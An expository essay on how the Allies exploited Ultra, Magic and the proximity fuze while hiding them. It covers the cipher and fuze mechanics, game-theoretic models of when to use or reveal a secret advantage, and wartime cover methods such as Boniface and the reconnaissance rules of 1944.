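# Using a secret technological advantage without revealing it: Ultra, Magic and the proximity fuze

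## Three wartime secrets: Ultra, Magic and the proximity fuze

Ultra, Magic and the proximity fuze were secret technical advantages that the Allies held over Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Ultra was the Allied code word for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, above all those of the German Enigma machine. Magic was the American name for intelligence from Japanese diplomatic ciphers, though writers often use it for other Japanese traffic too. The proximity fuze, also called the VT fuze, was a small radio device that detonated its shell near a target. The Allies gained from these secrets only by acting on them, and every action risked a compromise, the enemy's discovery that the source or device existed. The enemy's possible responses to such a discovery depended on how the ciphers and the fuze worked.

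### Enigma

Enigma was a family of cipher machines with a keyboard and a panel of lamps. When a clerk pressed a letter, a different letter lit up, and the clerk wrote that one down. *Solving the Enigma*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), traces the current from key to lamp (Wilcox, 2024). The current ran first through a plugboard, where cables swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, wheels whose internal wiring turned each of the 26 letters into another. A reflecting plate at the far end changed the letter again and sent the current back through the rotors by a different route, then through the plugboard to the lamp. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, which changed the current's path for each letter. As a result, all the cipher letters turned up about equally often, which defeated the old method of counting them to find which one stood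 for a common letter such as E.

The same circuit also worked in reverse, so a receiver with the same settings could type in the cipher text and read the message off the lamps. Reading a message therefore required the settings as well as a machine, and the Germans changed the settings daily. Clerks on each network followed a printed key list for the day's plugboard connections, the choice and order of the rotors, and the position of a movable ring on each rotor, then picked a new starting position for every message. Wilcox puts the theoretical number of ciphering possibilities at 3 × 10¹¹⁴, but German practice never reached that level of security. A codebreaker who found one network's settings could read its messages until the next change, but not those of other networks, which had their own key lists.

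Polish codebreakers were the first to break Enigma. In 1932 Poland's cipher bureau hired three mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski. Rejewski found equations that described the rotor wiring, but they had too many unknowns to solve. Some of the missing values came from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German cipher agency who sold Enigma documents and keys to French intelligence, which passed them to Warsaw. Rejewski then worked out the wiring of every rotor. He also guessed that the Germans had connected the plugboard to the first rotor in alphabetical order, which the British had never thought to try.

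That gave the Poles a copy of the machine but not the settings, which they found by exploiting a German precaution against garbled transmissions. To tell the receiver where to set the rotors, a clerk chose three letters, say LER, and enciphered them twice, as LERLER. The first and fourth cipher letters therefore stood for the same plain letter, three steps apart. In about one message in eight, the two cipher letters in such a pair were identical, which only some rotor positions could produce. Zygalski cut holes for those positions into sheets of paper and stacked them, and a hole that ran through the whole stack marked a possible setting. Rejewski designed a machine, the bomba, that searched the 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 rotor positions by brute force.

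Through 1938 these methods produced settings in two hours or less. Then the Germans added two rotors to the set. The machine still used three at a time, but choosing them from five raised the number of possible orders from 6 to 60. Rejewski recovered the new wiring, but Poland could not equip itself for a search ten times as large, and in July 1939 the Poles gave their results to the British and French.

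At Bletchley Park, the wartime home of Britain's codebreakers, Alan Turing saw that the Polish methods depended on the procedure the Germans used to send their starting positions, which could change at any time. Turing designed a machine that worked instead from a "crib", a stretch of plain text that the codebreakers assumed was in the message. If the crib implied that G had become L, the machine ruled out every rotor setting at which current could not pass from G to L. Gordon Welchman improved the machine by using the plugboard's symmetry. Because plugging A to E also plugged E to A, the machine could test each assumption in both directions. This cut the surviving settings from thousands to a handful, few enough to try by hand. The first of these "bombes" went to work in August 1940, and British Tabulating Machines built about 210 during the war.

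Each Enigma network had to be broken separately, and some had much more careful clerks than others, so no single date marks the breaking of Enigma. The German air force was lax. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, dates regular decrypts (the readable texts of enemy messages) from the spring of 1940, and for the following year they came only from two air force keys and one that the Germans used in the Norwegian campaign. The navy enforced its rules strictly and chose its three rotors from eight. It also encoded much of its text with a codebook before enciphering it, which left Bletchley Park short of cribs even after the British had recovered the extra rotors from U-boats. In May 1941, a British boarding party took a machine, codebooks and key lists from the submarine U-110, which enabled Bletchley Park to read naval Enigma with little delay from June.

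Bletchley Park began reading army keys in North Africa in September 1941, lost them in December, and did not have both main keys back, at an average delay of 24 hours, until June 1942. In February 1942 the U-boats added a fourth rotor and a new key, which the British called Shark and could not read for ten months. They broke it with the help of two books from another captured submarine, U-559, and a German mistake. Shore weather stations had only three-rotor machines, so U-boats sent weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, where it had no effect. Bletchley Park could solve those reports in the old way and then try the 26 positions of the fourth rotor on the day's other messages.

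### Purple and JN-25

Japan's diplomats changed to a new cipher machine early in 1939. The Americans called it Purple, and its predecessor Red. Cryptocellar's *How PURPLE Works* (2003) describes a machine that used stepping switches of the kind found in telephone exchanges, each with 25 positions, instead of rotors. The machine split the alphabet into two groups. Six letters went through one switch that advanced with every letter, so their scrambling repeated after 25 letters. The other twenty went through three switches in a row, and their scrambling repeated only after 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 letters. A plugboard set which typewriter letters belonged to each group.

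The US Army's codebreakers had largely solved Red, and the switch to Purple shut them out for about 18 months. NSA's *The Magic of Purple* (2021) recounts that some Japanese stations luckily used both machines for a while, which let the team predict the opening words of Purple messages. The team solved the group of six letters with pencil and paper because its cycle was short. The group of twenty remained unsolved until 20 September 1940, when the statistician Genevieve Grotjan noticed repeated sequences in six partly reconstructed messages. A week later, according to the army historian Bigelow, the team had its first two complete decrypts. Leo Rosen, an engineer on the team, built a working equivalent of Purple out of telephone switches, though no one in the West had seen the original.

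Japanese clerks encrypted messages by hand in the navy's main operational code, which the Americans called JN-25. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook of about 27,500 entries and wrote down the number beside it. The clerk then added the next number from a second book, which held 300 pages of 100 random five-digit numbers each, called additives. The clerk added digit by digit, without carrying, so if the code number was 20135 and the additive was 48271, the clerk sent 68306. An indicator in the message showed the receiver where in the additive book to start subtracting.

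The system was weak because clerks reused the same additives. When two messages started from the same place in the book, a codebreaker could subtract one from the other to cancel the additives, leaving the difference between two code numbers. With enough overlapping messages, and IBM machines to sort them, the US Navy's analysts could work out the additives and remove them. They then used stereotyped messages, such as requests to enter port, to work out what each code number meant.

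JN-25 therefore had to be rebuilt entry by entry, and a new book undid much of the work, whereas anyone with the Purple machine and the day's settings could read a whole message. NSA's *JN-25* (2021) lists a new version of the code in December 1940 and three new additive books in 1941, the last of them on 4 December, three days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. By August 1941 the Americans had recovered only about 2,000 code groups, mostly numerals and stock phrases. They were also short of people, and *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, a historical study of the US Navy's codebreaking, records that diplomatic messages took up most of the effort. At the end of 1941, then, Washington could read Tokyo's messages to its ambassadors but not its orders to the fleet, and JN-25 became a critical source only later.

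### The proximity fuze

Hitting an aircraft with a shell was mostly a problem of timing. A contact fuze needed a direct hit, while a time fuze burst the shell after an interval that the gunners had to predict and set before firing. A small error in that interval could make the shell burst too far away to do damage. A 5-inch naval shell could damage an aircraft within about 70 yards, so the gunners wanted a fuze that could detect when it was that close.

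The fuze was a radio transmitter and receiver in the nose of the shell. It sent out a continuous signal, and an aircraft reflected some of it. Because shell and target were closing on each other, the echo came back at a slightly higher frequency, through the same Doppler effect that raises the pitch of an approaching siren. The shift is about 2*vf*/*c*, where *f* is the transmitter's frequency, *v* the closing speed and *c* the speed of light. At 100 megahertz and 500 metres per second, it is about 330 cycles per second. The echo mixed with the outgoing signal to produce a beat at that low frequency, which was easy to amplify and grew stronger as the target came nearer. According to NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, an account of sister fuzes for bombs and rockets, when the signal reached a set strength it tripped a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that acts as a switch, and the thyratron discharged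 into the detonator.

The designers set the distance of the burst by choosing that strength. They also used the body of the shell as the antenna, which made the fuze most sensitive to targets at its sides, where most of the fragments fly.

None of this was difficult on a laboratory bench, but the fuze had to work after being fired from a gun. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, gives the forces as 20,000 times gravity on firing and a spin of about 500 turns a second. Glass radio tubes had to survive both inside a space the size of a pint milk bottle. British scientists had thought the problem could not be solved during the war. The American team started from the tiny tubes in hearing aids, fired them from guns, dug them up and strengthened whatever had broken. For later models they made a battery that stayed inert until the shock of firing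 broke a glass capsule of electrolyte inside it.

In January 1942 just over half of a test batch of proximity fuzes worked. That August the cruiser USS *Cleveland* shot down all three of its target drones with four bursts. The fuze was first used in combat on 5 January 1943, when four Japanese bombers attacked a task force in the Pacific. The cruiser USS *Helena* shot one down with its second salvo. The US Navy later judged proximity fuzes about three times as effective as time fuzes against aircraft.

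### How each advantage could end

The owner of a cipher can change it without proof that anyone has broken it, so Ultra and Magic lasted only as long as people in Berlin and Tokyo trusted their own systems. Wilcox traces the fourth rotor of 1942 to Admiral Karl Dönitz, the commander of the U-boats, who suspected that the Allies were reading his messages and was not satisfied when the German high command told him that Enigma was unbreakable. The new rotor kept the Allies from reading U-boat traffic for ten months. Routine improvements could do as much damage, but in each of these cases the codebreakers eventually found a way back in.

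The fuze faced a different danger, which was that the enemy might recover one and copy it. The idea was no secret, since inventors in several countries had patented proximity devices, and German engineers had worked on them since the early 1930s without finishing one. According to a 1945 document in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, the Americans had a fuze that worked and that factories could mass-produce. An enemy would have learned little about how to build one from seeing shells burst close to aircraft, but a single unexploded shell would have shown how to make the tubes and the battery. For most of the war, the Allies therefore did not fire the fuze where the enemy might pick one up.

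A specimen would also have shown the enemy how to jam the fuze. It fired on any signal of the right kind and strength, so a transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could in principle imitate the echo and burst the shells early. The navy's engineers conceded that their fuzes were still "relatively vulnerable" to such measures, which no enemy had yet tried. A jammer might have been quick to build. Copying the fuze would have taken longer, since the Americans needed more than two years and a large part of their electronics industry to get from the first experiments to the fleet. Codebreakers might regain access to a cipher by breaking the new key, but the Allies could not take back the fuze's design once the enemy had it.

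| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1939 | Japanese diplomats begin to use Purple |
| July 1939 | Polish codebreakers give the British and French their work on Enigma |
| Spring 1940 | Bletchley Park begins regular decryption of German air force Enigma |
| September 1940 | US Army codebreakers complete their first Purple decrypts |
| June 1941 | Bletchley Park reads naval Enigma with little delay |
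| September 1941 | Bletchley Park breaks German army keys in North Africa |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |
| February 1942 | U-boats adopt the fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park loses their traffic |
| December 1942 | Bletchley Park breaks Shark |
| January 1943 | USS *Helena* shoots down an aircraft with proximity-fuzed shells |
| December 1944 | The Allies release the fuze for unrestricted use |
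| September 1945 | The US Navy makes the fuze public |

The public heard about the fuze within weeks of Japan's surrender. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Radio Proximity Fuse* (1945) reported in New Zealand that the Assistant Secretary of the Navy had called it second only to the atomic bomb among the war's scientific developments on 20 September 1945. The breaking of the Japanese codes was public by December. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, told a Senate committee that the disclosure was a terrible tragedy. According to The Press' *U.S. Code Breaking Disclosures* (1945), the Americans had been playing poker "with a mirror behind another man's hand".

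Ultra stayed secret for almost thirty more years. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* (1977), lists the hints that readers missed. David Kahn's large 1967 history of codebreaking credited the Soviets with reading Enigma messages but recorded no Western success. In 1973 Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had bought Schmidt's documents, told much of the story in a book, but few people in Britain or America noticed it because it was in French. *The Ultra Secret*, published in 1974, caused a sensation. Its author, F. W. Winterbotham, was a former Royal Air Force group captain who wrote largely from memory. A CIA reviewer complained that he had muddled the extent of the success and treated Ultra as another word for Enigma decrypts, when the term covered decrypts from any high-level system. Official records followed during the 1970s. Hinsley points out that the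 standard histories of the war written before then described events that Ultra had helped bring about, but could not mention it.

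## When to use a secret that use can destroy

Each time the owner of a secret advantage could use it, they must weigh a gain now against a better chance of still having the advantage later. Suppose a decrypt gives the position of an enemy supply ship. Sinking the ship brings an immediate gain, but the enemy may ask how the attackers found it and change the cipher. Sparing the ship gives up that gain but makes it more likely that the owner can still read the cipher on a later, perhaps more important, occasion. Even then, the enemy may change the cipher as a routine precaution.

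### Cancelled, copied or countered

An enemy who learns of an advantage can cancel it, copy it or adopt a countermeasure. Cancelling it means removing the weakness it depends on. The Germans could do this to Ultra by changing a cipher, even if they only suspected that the British were reading it.

Copying a secret device takes much more knowledge than countering it, and usually a specimen or a design. The first owner can still use the device afterwards, but so can the enemy, who may have more targets for it. The first owner can therefore end up worse off than if nobody had invented it.

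A countermeasure makes the advantage less effective without giving it to the enemy. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet ballistic missile submarines very successfully, and its leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did make their submarines quieter, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. Rebuilding a submarine fleet is slow and expensive, but a new cipher key can take effect overnight. A single exposure can also lead to more than one response, as the capture of a proximity fuze might have done.

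### Waiting for high stakes

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) observed that cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons can all surprise an opponent, but that using them usually risks revealing them. He asked when the owner of such a resource should take that risk and when it should save the resource for a more important event.

Axelrod illustrated when to use such a resource with a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs the player money. A player who acts on the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher does best, averaging $8.25, while waiting for a five or higher averages only $6 and holding out for a six loses $3. The best policy is therefore to hold the resource back until the stakes reach a certain threshold, then use it. The stakes depend on how much the resource would help as well as how much the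 event matters, so a source on tank operations is worth little even in an important air battle.

Thirty-five years later Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into an opponent's computers. In each period, say a year, an occasion to use the resource arises with stakes *s*. The owner knows the current stakes and how often high and low stakes occur, but not when the high ones will come. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the resource will still work next period if the owner uses it now, and persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work if the owner does not. A discount factor, *w*, makes a gain next period count for somewhat less than the same gain now.

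Let *T* be the threshold, *p* the chance that the stakes reach it, and *m* the average stakes when they do. (Axelrod and Iliev write these last two as Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) and *G*(*T*).) If *V* is the value of having the resource, using it is worth *m* + *wSV* on average, and holding it is worth *wPV*. Weighting each by how often it happens gives

*V* = *p*(*m* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

and collecting the terms in *V* gives

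*V* = *pm* / (1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)).

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. It also follows from comparing the two options on a given day. Using the resource brings *s* + *wSV* and holding it brings *wPV*, so the owner should use it when

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the resource. *P* − *S* is the risk that use adds to the risk the resource faces anyway, and *V* is what the owner stands to lose.

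Suppose again that the roll of a die sets the stakes, from 1 to 6. A gain next period counts as much as one now (*w* = 1), and an unused resource has a 90% chance of lasting another period (*P* = 0.9). Good cover, a believable alternative explanation for what the owner did, raises stealth. The table compares a resource that has a 50% chance of surviving use with one that has an 80% chance because of good cover.

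| Use it when the stakes are | *p* | *m* | *V* if *S* = 0.5 | *V* if *S* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4 | 7.7 | **18.2** |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| 4 or more | 1/2 | 5 | **8.3** | 16.7 |
| 5 or more | 1/3 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

Without cover, the owner should wait for an opportunity worth at least 4, because using the secret carries an expected loss of 0.4 × 8.3, or about 3.3. With cover, that loss falls to about 1.8, and the owner should act on anything worth 2 or more. Cover helps far more here than patience. Waiting for a 4 instead of acting every time raises the value of the uncovered resource from 7.0 to 8.3, while cover more than doubles it. A slightly wrong threshold matters much less. An owner who has good cover but still waits for a 4 loses about 8% of the resource's potential value.

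Persistence has the opposite effect, because the longer a secret would keep, the more its owner has to lose by using it. In a similar example with *w* = 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence, Axelrod and Iliev found that an owner should use a resource at once, however low the stakes, if it has only a 10% chance of lasting the year unused, but should wait for a 4 if it is certain to last. Rare but very large stakes are also a reason to wait. If the six faces of the die stand for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the uncovered resource in the table should wait for a 16, which is the fifth face instead of the fourth.

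Estimating the two probabilities is harder than using them. Axelrod and Iliev offered benchmarks for computer break-ins. Attacks through "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not know about, lasted 312 days on average before discovery. Over three years, others independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers, which suggests a persistence close to 1. Both figures depend on the target, since an alert one discovers intrusions and repairs flaws sooner. Persistence also falls as more people look for the same flaws, so a growing market for them should lead owners to use theirs earlier and when less is at stake.

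### How well the model fits

Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, fits the rule for early use. It depended on four zero-day flaws, any of which someone might have repaired, so it probably would not have stayed usable for long if held back. Its designers also hid it by making it damage centrifuges in short bursts and keep the control panel from showing what was happening, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The attackers apparently used it as soon as they could.

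Axelrod and Iliev thought China made a mistake by halting rare-earth exports in September 2010, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler. China supplied 97% of the world's exports of these metals, which electronics makers need, and Japan released the captain within three days. China's hold on the market might have lasted for years if nobody had drawn attention to it, but the cutoff prompted Japan, the United States and others to invest in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had used a persistent advantage with very little stealth in a minor dispute. The countermeasure took longer than they expected, however, since China used rare-earth export controls as leverage again in 2025.

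These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because nobody measured stealth or persistence beforehand. Everyday Chinese computer espionage took place when little was at stake, and Axelrod and Iliev inferred from this that the Chinese may have expected low persistence or high stealth. Almost any timing can look reasonable when the expectations behind it are inferred from the timing itself.

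Paulson and Griffin objected in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that the model defines stakes too poorly to be useful, since people in a tense political setting consider every situation high-stakes. They also objected that it treats stakes as independent of time, when tomorrow's stakes usually depend on today's. A planner who knows that an invasion is months away has better information than a die roll can give, and may be right to save the secret when the simple rule would call for using it. Axelrod had proved in 1979 that a threshold is the best policy under the model's assumptions, but also that it may not be when each situation depends on the one before.

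They also complained that the model leaves out losses. When Germany discovered that its chancellor's phone was bugged, for example, the United States lost some German goodwill as well as a source. Axelrod and Iliev had said that estimates of gain should include such harm, but their formula has no separate term for it, though one is easy to add. Suppose the owner loses a further 5 if the resource is lost after use. With *S* = 0.5, the expected extra loss from each use is 2.5. In the die example, the best threshold rises from 4 to 5, and the value of the resource falls from 8.3 to 4.3.

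Paulson and Griffin's own model adds up the gains and losses from using a weapon on a given date. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should use the weapon immediately or never. Waiting makes sense only if the gains vary in some other way. Paulson and Griffin simulated 10,000 random paths of gains over ten periods and found that the best date depended heavily on how much the gains fluctuated. But they picked the best date on each path after seeing the whole path, which a real owner cannot do, so the simulation is a poor guide to when to act.

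### An enemy who draws conclusions

In Axelrod's model the enemy discovers the secret with a fixed probability. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler instead studied an enemy who infers what the owner knows from what the owner does. They did this work between 1965 and 1968, partly with Richard Stearns, as research on arms control negotiations, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). A country in such talks might try to infer the size of the other side's arsenal from how that side behaves.

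*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives the standard example. A coin toss picks one of two games, A or B, which the players then repeat. Only Player 1 learns which game the coin picked. In each round, Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom while Player 2 chooses Left or Right. The numbers are what Player 1 wins from Player 2. Both players see every move, but Player 2 does not see the winnings during play.

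| | A, Left | A, Right | B, Left | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The obvious way to use the secret is to play Top in game A and Bottom in game B. Player 1 then wins 1/2 on average in the first round, when Player 2 can only guess which game they are in. But Player 1's move reveals which game it is. After seeing Top, Player 2 plays Right in every later round, and Player 1 never wins again.

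Player 1 can instead ignore the secret and choose between Top and Bottom by tossing a coin each round. Player 2 then learns nothing, and Player 1 wins an average of 1/4 per round. Over two rounds this earns as much as using the secret, and over three or more it earns more. In a long game no strategy can average more than 1/4 per round. Player 1 would earn the same without knowing which game it was, so the secret is worth nothing in the long run.

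This changes when the game has a last round, because Player 1 has nothing left to protect after it. *Using or Hiding Private Information* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) calculates the best play for games of up to five rounds. In games of two or three rounds, Player 1 should hide the information until the last round and then use it. In games of four or five rounds, Player 1 gains a tiny amount by revealing very little of the information earlier. A country likewise has less reason to protect a wartime secret as the end of the war approaches, unless it expects to need the secret afterwards.

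Other payoffs reverse the advice. Suppose Player 1 never wins, but loses 1 when it plays Bottom against Right in game A or Top against Left in game B. It can avoid every loss by playing Top in A and Bottom in B. Player 2 learns which game it is after one round but cannot use that knowledge. If Player 1 hid the secret by tossing a coin, it would lose 1/4 a round. An owner should therefore use a secret openly if the enemy has no good way to counter it.

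In some games Player 1 should reveal part of the secret. In one of Renault's examples Player 2 has a third choice, and Player 1 earns nothing in the long run by either full use or complete concealment. The best strategy is to pick one row at the start and keep to it, choosing the row that suits the true game with probability 3/4 and the wrong row with probability 1/4. Because Player 1 sometimes picks the wrong row, a watching Player 2 becomes only 75% confident about which game it is. Player 2 is then too uncertain to choose the reply that would be perfect against a known game, and Player 1 earns 1 a round.

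Aumann and Maschler proved a rule that covers all these cases. Let *u*(*q*) be what Player 1 can earn per round by ignoring the secret when Player 2 believes with probability *q* that the game is A. By revealing some information, Player 1 can move that belief up or down, as long as the possible new beliefs average out to the old one. Player 1 can therefore earn the corresponding weighted average of *u* at the new beliefs. The best of these averages lie on the concavification of *u*, the lowest curve that never dips below *u* and never bends upward. In the first example, *u*(*q*) = *q*(1 − *q*), an arch that is already its own concavification, so Player 1 gains nothing by revealing. In the second example the arch is upside down, so Player 1 does best by revealing everything.

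The theorem concerns average payoffs over an endless game. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of it to a much wider class of long-run payoffs. The informed player can still guarantee the amount given by the concavification, but for some payoffs the uninformed player may be unable to stop the informed player from getting more.

All of this assumes that Player 2 knows it faces an informed opponent. Germany and Japan did not know that the Allies were reading their ciphers, so a successful attack revealed less to them than Top reveals to Player 2. They might attribute the attack's success to air reconnaissance or luck. The games therefore overstate how quickly using a secret reveals it, but they describe well what happens once the enemy takes seriously the possibility that its opponent is informed.

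People find it hard to hide what they know, even when hiding it is the better strategy. Jacquemet and Koessler had pairs of people in Strasbourg play games of one to five rounds for real money. In the game where concealment is best, informed players should have made the revealing move about half the time in the rounds before the last. They made it between 58% and 89% of the time, depending on the round and the length of the game. They held back more when many rounds remained, and they still earned more than players who had no information. In the five-round game, they averaged 2.65 points a round, compared with 2.10 for uninformed players and the 3.07 they would have earned with perfect play.

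### Revealing a secret on purpose

In the models so far, the owner gains nothing when the enemy learns of the secret. In peacetime, however, the owner may benefit only if the enemy knows, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Green and Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for military abilities that may stop working once an adversary learns of them. Such an ability has no political effect while the owner hides it. If the owner only announces it, the adversary may not believe the claim, but if the owner demonstrates it, the adversary may learn how to defeat it.

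Most earlier scholars concluded that states seldom have reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argued that long peacetime competition is different because states also want to impress rivals and reassure allies. They found that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated, so that losing it would matter less, and if the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt.

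Their 2017 essay gives an example of each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it was hard to replace and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses easily. In 1983 they published radio intercepts to show that the Soviets were lying about how they had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to collect such intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it expensive to change their communications and would probably have resisted the change.

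An owner may also be able to show what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe an apparent American campaign in the 1980s to let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. That is consistent with a successful deception, but stealth may simply have been hard to counter. Holmes's review of the later article, *Article Review 145* (2020), likewise recommends revealing what a force can do and withholding the technical data. Holmes adds that secrecy does military harm even in war, since people who can never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions are likely to use it badly.

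In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange that includes a reply by Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised a different danger: diffusion, the spread of a technology to others. A rival that cannot counter a newly revealed weapon may still learn that such a weapon is possible and build one, and so may other states. Hiding the mechanism, as in the stealth case, gives a copier less to work with but still shows that the thing can be done. Showing this would have revealed little in the case of the proximity fuze, whose principle was no secret, but it would reveal much more if rivals had not known that the thing was possible.

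## Cover: giving the enemy another explanation

Cover gives the enemy a false explanation of how its opponent learned something, whereas plain secrecy keeps the enemy from noticing anything at all. In the dice example, cover more than doubled the value of the secret. The British could hide Bletchley Park, but they could not hide a sunken ship from the navy that had lost it. They could only influence what that navy thought had led the attackers to the ship.

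Cover also differs from deception about plans, which misleads the enemy about an opponent's strength or next move. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used leaks and double agents to make a German intelligence officer, Colonel von Roenne, overestimate their forces in England. According to the CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies*, Ultra decrypts supported this deception by showing the Allies how well it was working.

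### Boniface

Early in the war, the British passed high-grade decrypts to officials disguised as reports from secret agents. Churchill called the material "Boniface" and, according to Deutsch, expected an enemy who came across the name to think he was relying on a super agent. The story was sensible because every government used spies, and a hunt for one would have led the Germans to investigate their own staff instead of their ciphers.

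The story also misled people on the British side. Brigadier Tiltman, the senior British liaison officer for codebreaking in Washington, described the results for *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), a review that the United States Communications Intelligence Board compiled around 1951. Some officials knew where the reports came from and used them properly. Others guessed the source correctly, but the codebreakers had no control over these officials, who sometimes used the reports carelessly. The rest believed the story and threw the reports away as the "worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels".

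Those who threw the reports away had reason to doubt them, since a spy may be lying or repeating gossip, while a decrypt contains the enemy's own words. By disguising decrypts as agents' reports, the British protected the source but also hid the best reason for believing it. Officials who guessed the real source were a danger because nobody had briefed them on a secret they were not supposed to know. The British gave up the agent story by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons and not because it had failed as cover.

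American officers met the same difficulty in France. Their Sixth Army Group commanded the French First Army, whose officers could not see Ultra. The Americans estimated that the German forces opposite were about a quarter the size of the French army, while the French thought they were four times its size. The French could judge the American estimates only by whether earlier ones had turned out to be right, and they protested for about six months before they began to trust them.

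### The rules of March 1944

On 15 March 1944 the US War Department sent out rules on Ultra, agreed with the British, for Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, to take effect on 1 April. The rules listed four things that might make the Germans suspicious: a captured document, an intercepted message, a prisoner's remark and an ill-considered action. Much of the text covered who could see Ultra and how to handle the documents, but one short part told commanders how to act on the intelligence.

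Commanders had to camouflage any action based on Ultra so that the enemy could not tell from the action that Ultra was its only basis. They could therefore use Ultra for an attack if an air photograph could also have prompted it.

The rules also forbade taking any risk with the source for a momentary tactical advantage. A literal reading would have stopped most uses of Ultra in battle, since nearly all carried some risk. In practice the rule worked like Axelrod's threshold. Commanders were expected to let small opportunities pass, but the rule didn't specify how large an opportunity had to be to justify the risk.

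Commanders could attack a specific target revealed by Ultra, on land or at sea, only if they also carried out suitable reconnaissance. Rules from August 1945 for lower-grade radio intelligence in the Pacific made the purpose more explicit by requiring reconnaissance early enough, and of such a kind, that the enemy would believe it had prompted the attack.

Many of those who carried out these attacks were not allowed to see Ultra. Their commander had to turn the intelligence into an ordinary operational order, leaving out the precise time, date and place of any enemy operation and the name of any ship that Ultra had revealed. If the Germans captured an order with these details, they might match it to one of their own messages. Pilots could be captured too, so briefing officers told them only what they needed and what air reconnaissance or some other source might have supplied.

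Delay could also serve as cover. Staff officers could include Ultra information about German units in ordinary secret documents once enough time had passed that the enemy might think it came from another source.

### Five disguises

The USCIB review sorted the Allies' methods into five types. Reconnaissance before an attack was the most visible to the enemy. According to the Wikipedia article *Cryptanalysis of Italian naval codes*, after the British broke Italian naval Enigma, they would send an aircraft to a warship's known position before attacking the ship, so that the Italians would think the aircraft had found it. People on the Allied side could also conclude that intelligence came from aircraft. Lewis Powell, later a US Supreme Court justice, was an intelligence officer with an American bomber group in North Africa before he worked with Ultra. In *ULTRA MEMOIR*, an interview with Kohn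 and Putney, he recalled thinking that some information came from British Coastal Command's reconnaissance aircraft, though he "really did not know".

The Allies could also attribute the information to a less secret source, such as a prisoner, a deserter or an agent, and sometimes they invented the report. When Ultra revealed something that the French First Army urgently needed to know, two American officers at Sixth Army Group could usually "concoct an approximately correct story" from agents' reports, air reconnaissance and similar sources. A third cover was lower-grade radio intelligence, a method the Ninth Air Force developed furthest.

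A fourth method was to put conclusions drawn from Ultra into ordinary intelligence papers. Suppose officers at Allied Force Headquarters in the Mediterranean knew from Ultra that a certain German division was moving up to the front in Italy. They might write that air photographs or a prisoner's statement suggested the move, but only if that evidence really existed. Otherwise, they could write that the Germans had suffered heavy casualties and would probably bring up one of five available divisions, including the one they knew was coming. Once a less secret source confirmed the move, they could report it openly. The First Allied Airborne Army wrote two assessments of the German air force for each planned operation. One relied entirely on Ultra and went to the general staff, and the other used general terms and went to corps commanders and divisional intelligence officers.

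Finally, a commander could issue an order without giving the reason for it. On Okinawa in 1945, the commander of the amphibious force passed Ultra to the army corps ashore as orders of this kind. The corps staff objected because they wanted to judge the original intelligence themselves instead of relying on a vaguer order. American submarine captains in the Pacific received specific information, but the navy rewrote the messages and added American slang to ward off suspicion about their source. In the Atlantic, the US Navy presented U-boat positions from decrypts as the results of direction finding.

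Occasionally the Allies did not need to disguise their use of Ultra. At one stage their aircraft were attacking towns and villages a dozen miles behind the German front every day. If Ultra showed that a German division was assembling in one village, planners added that village to the next list of targets, and the Germans learned nothing from one more raid among so many.

### Lower-grade radio intelligence

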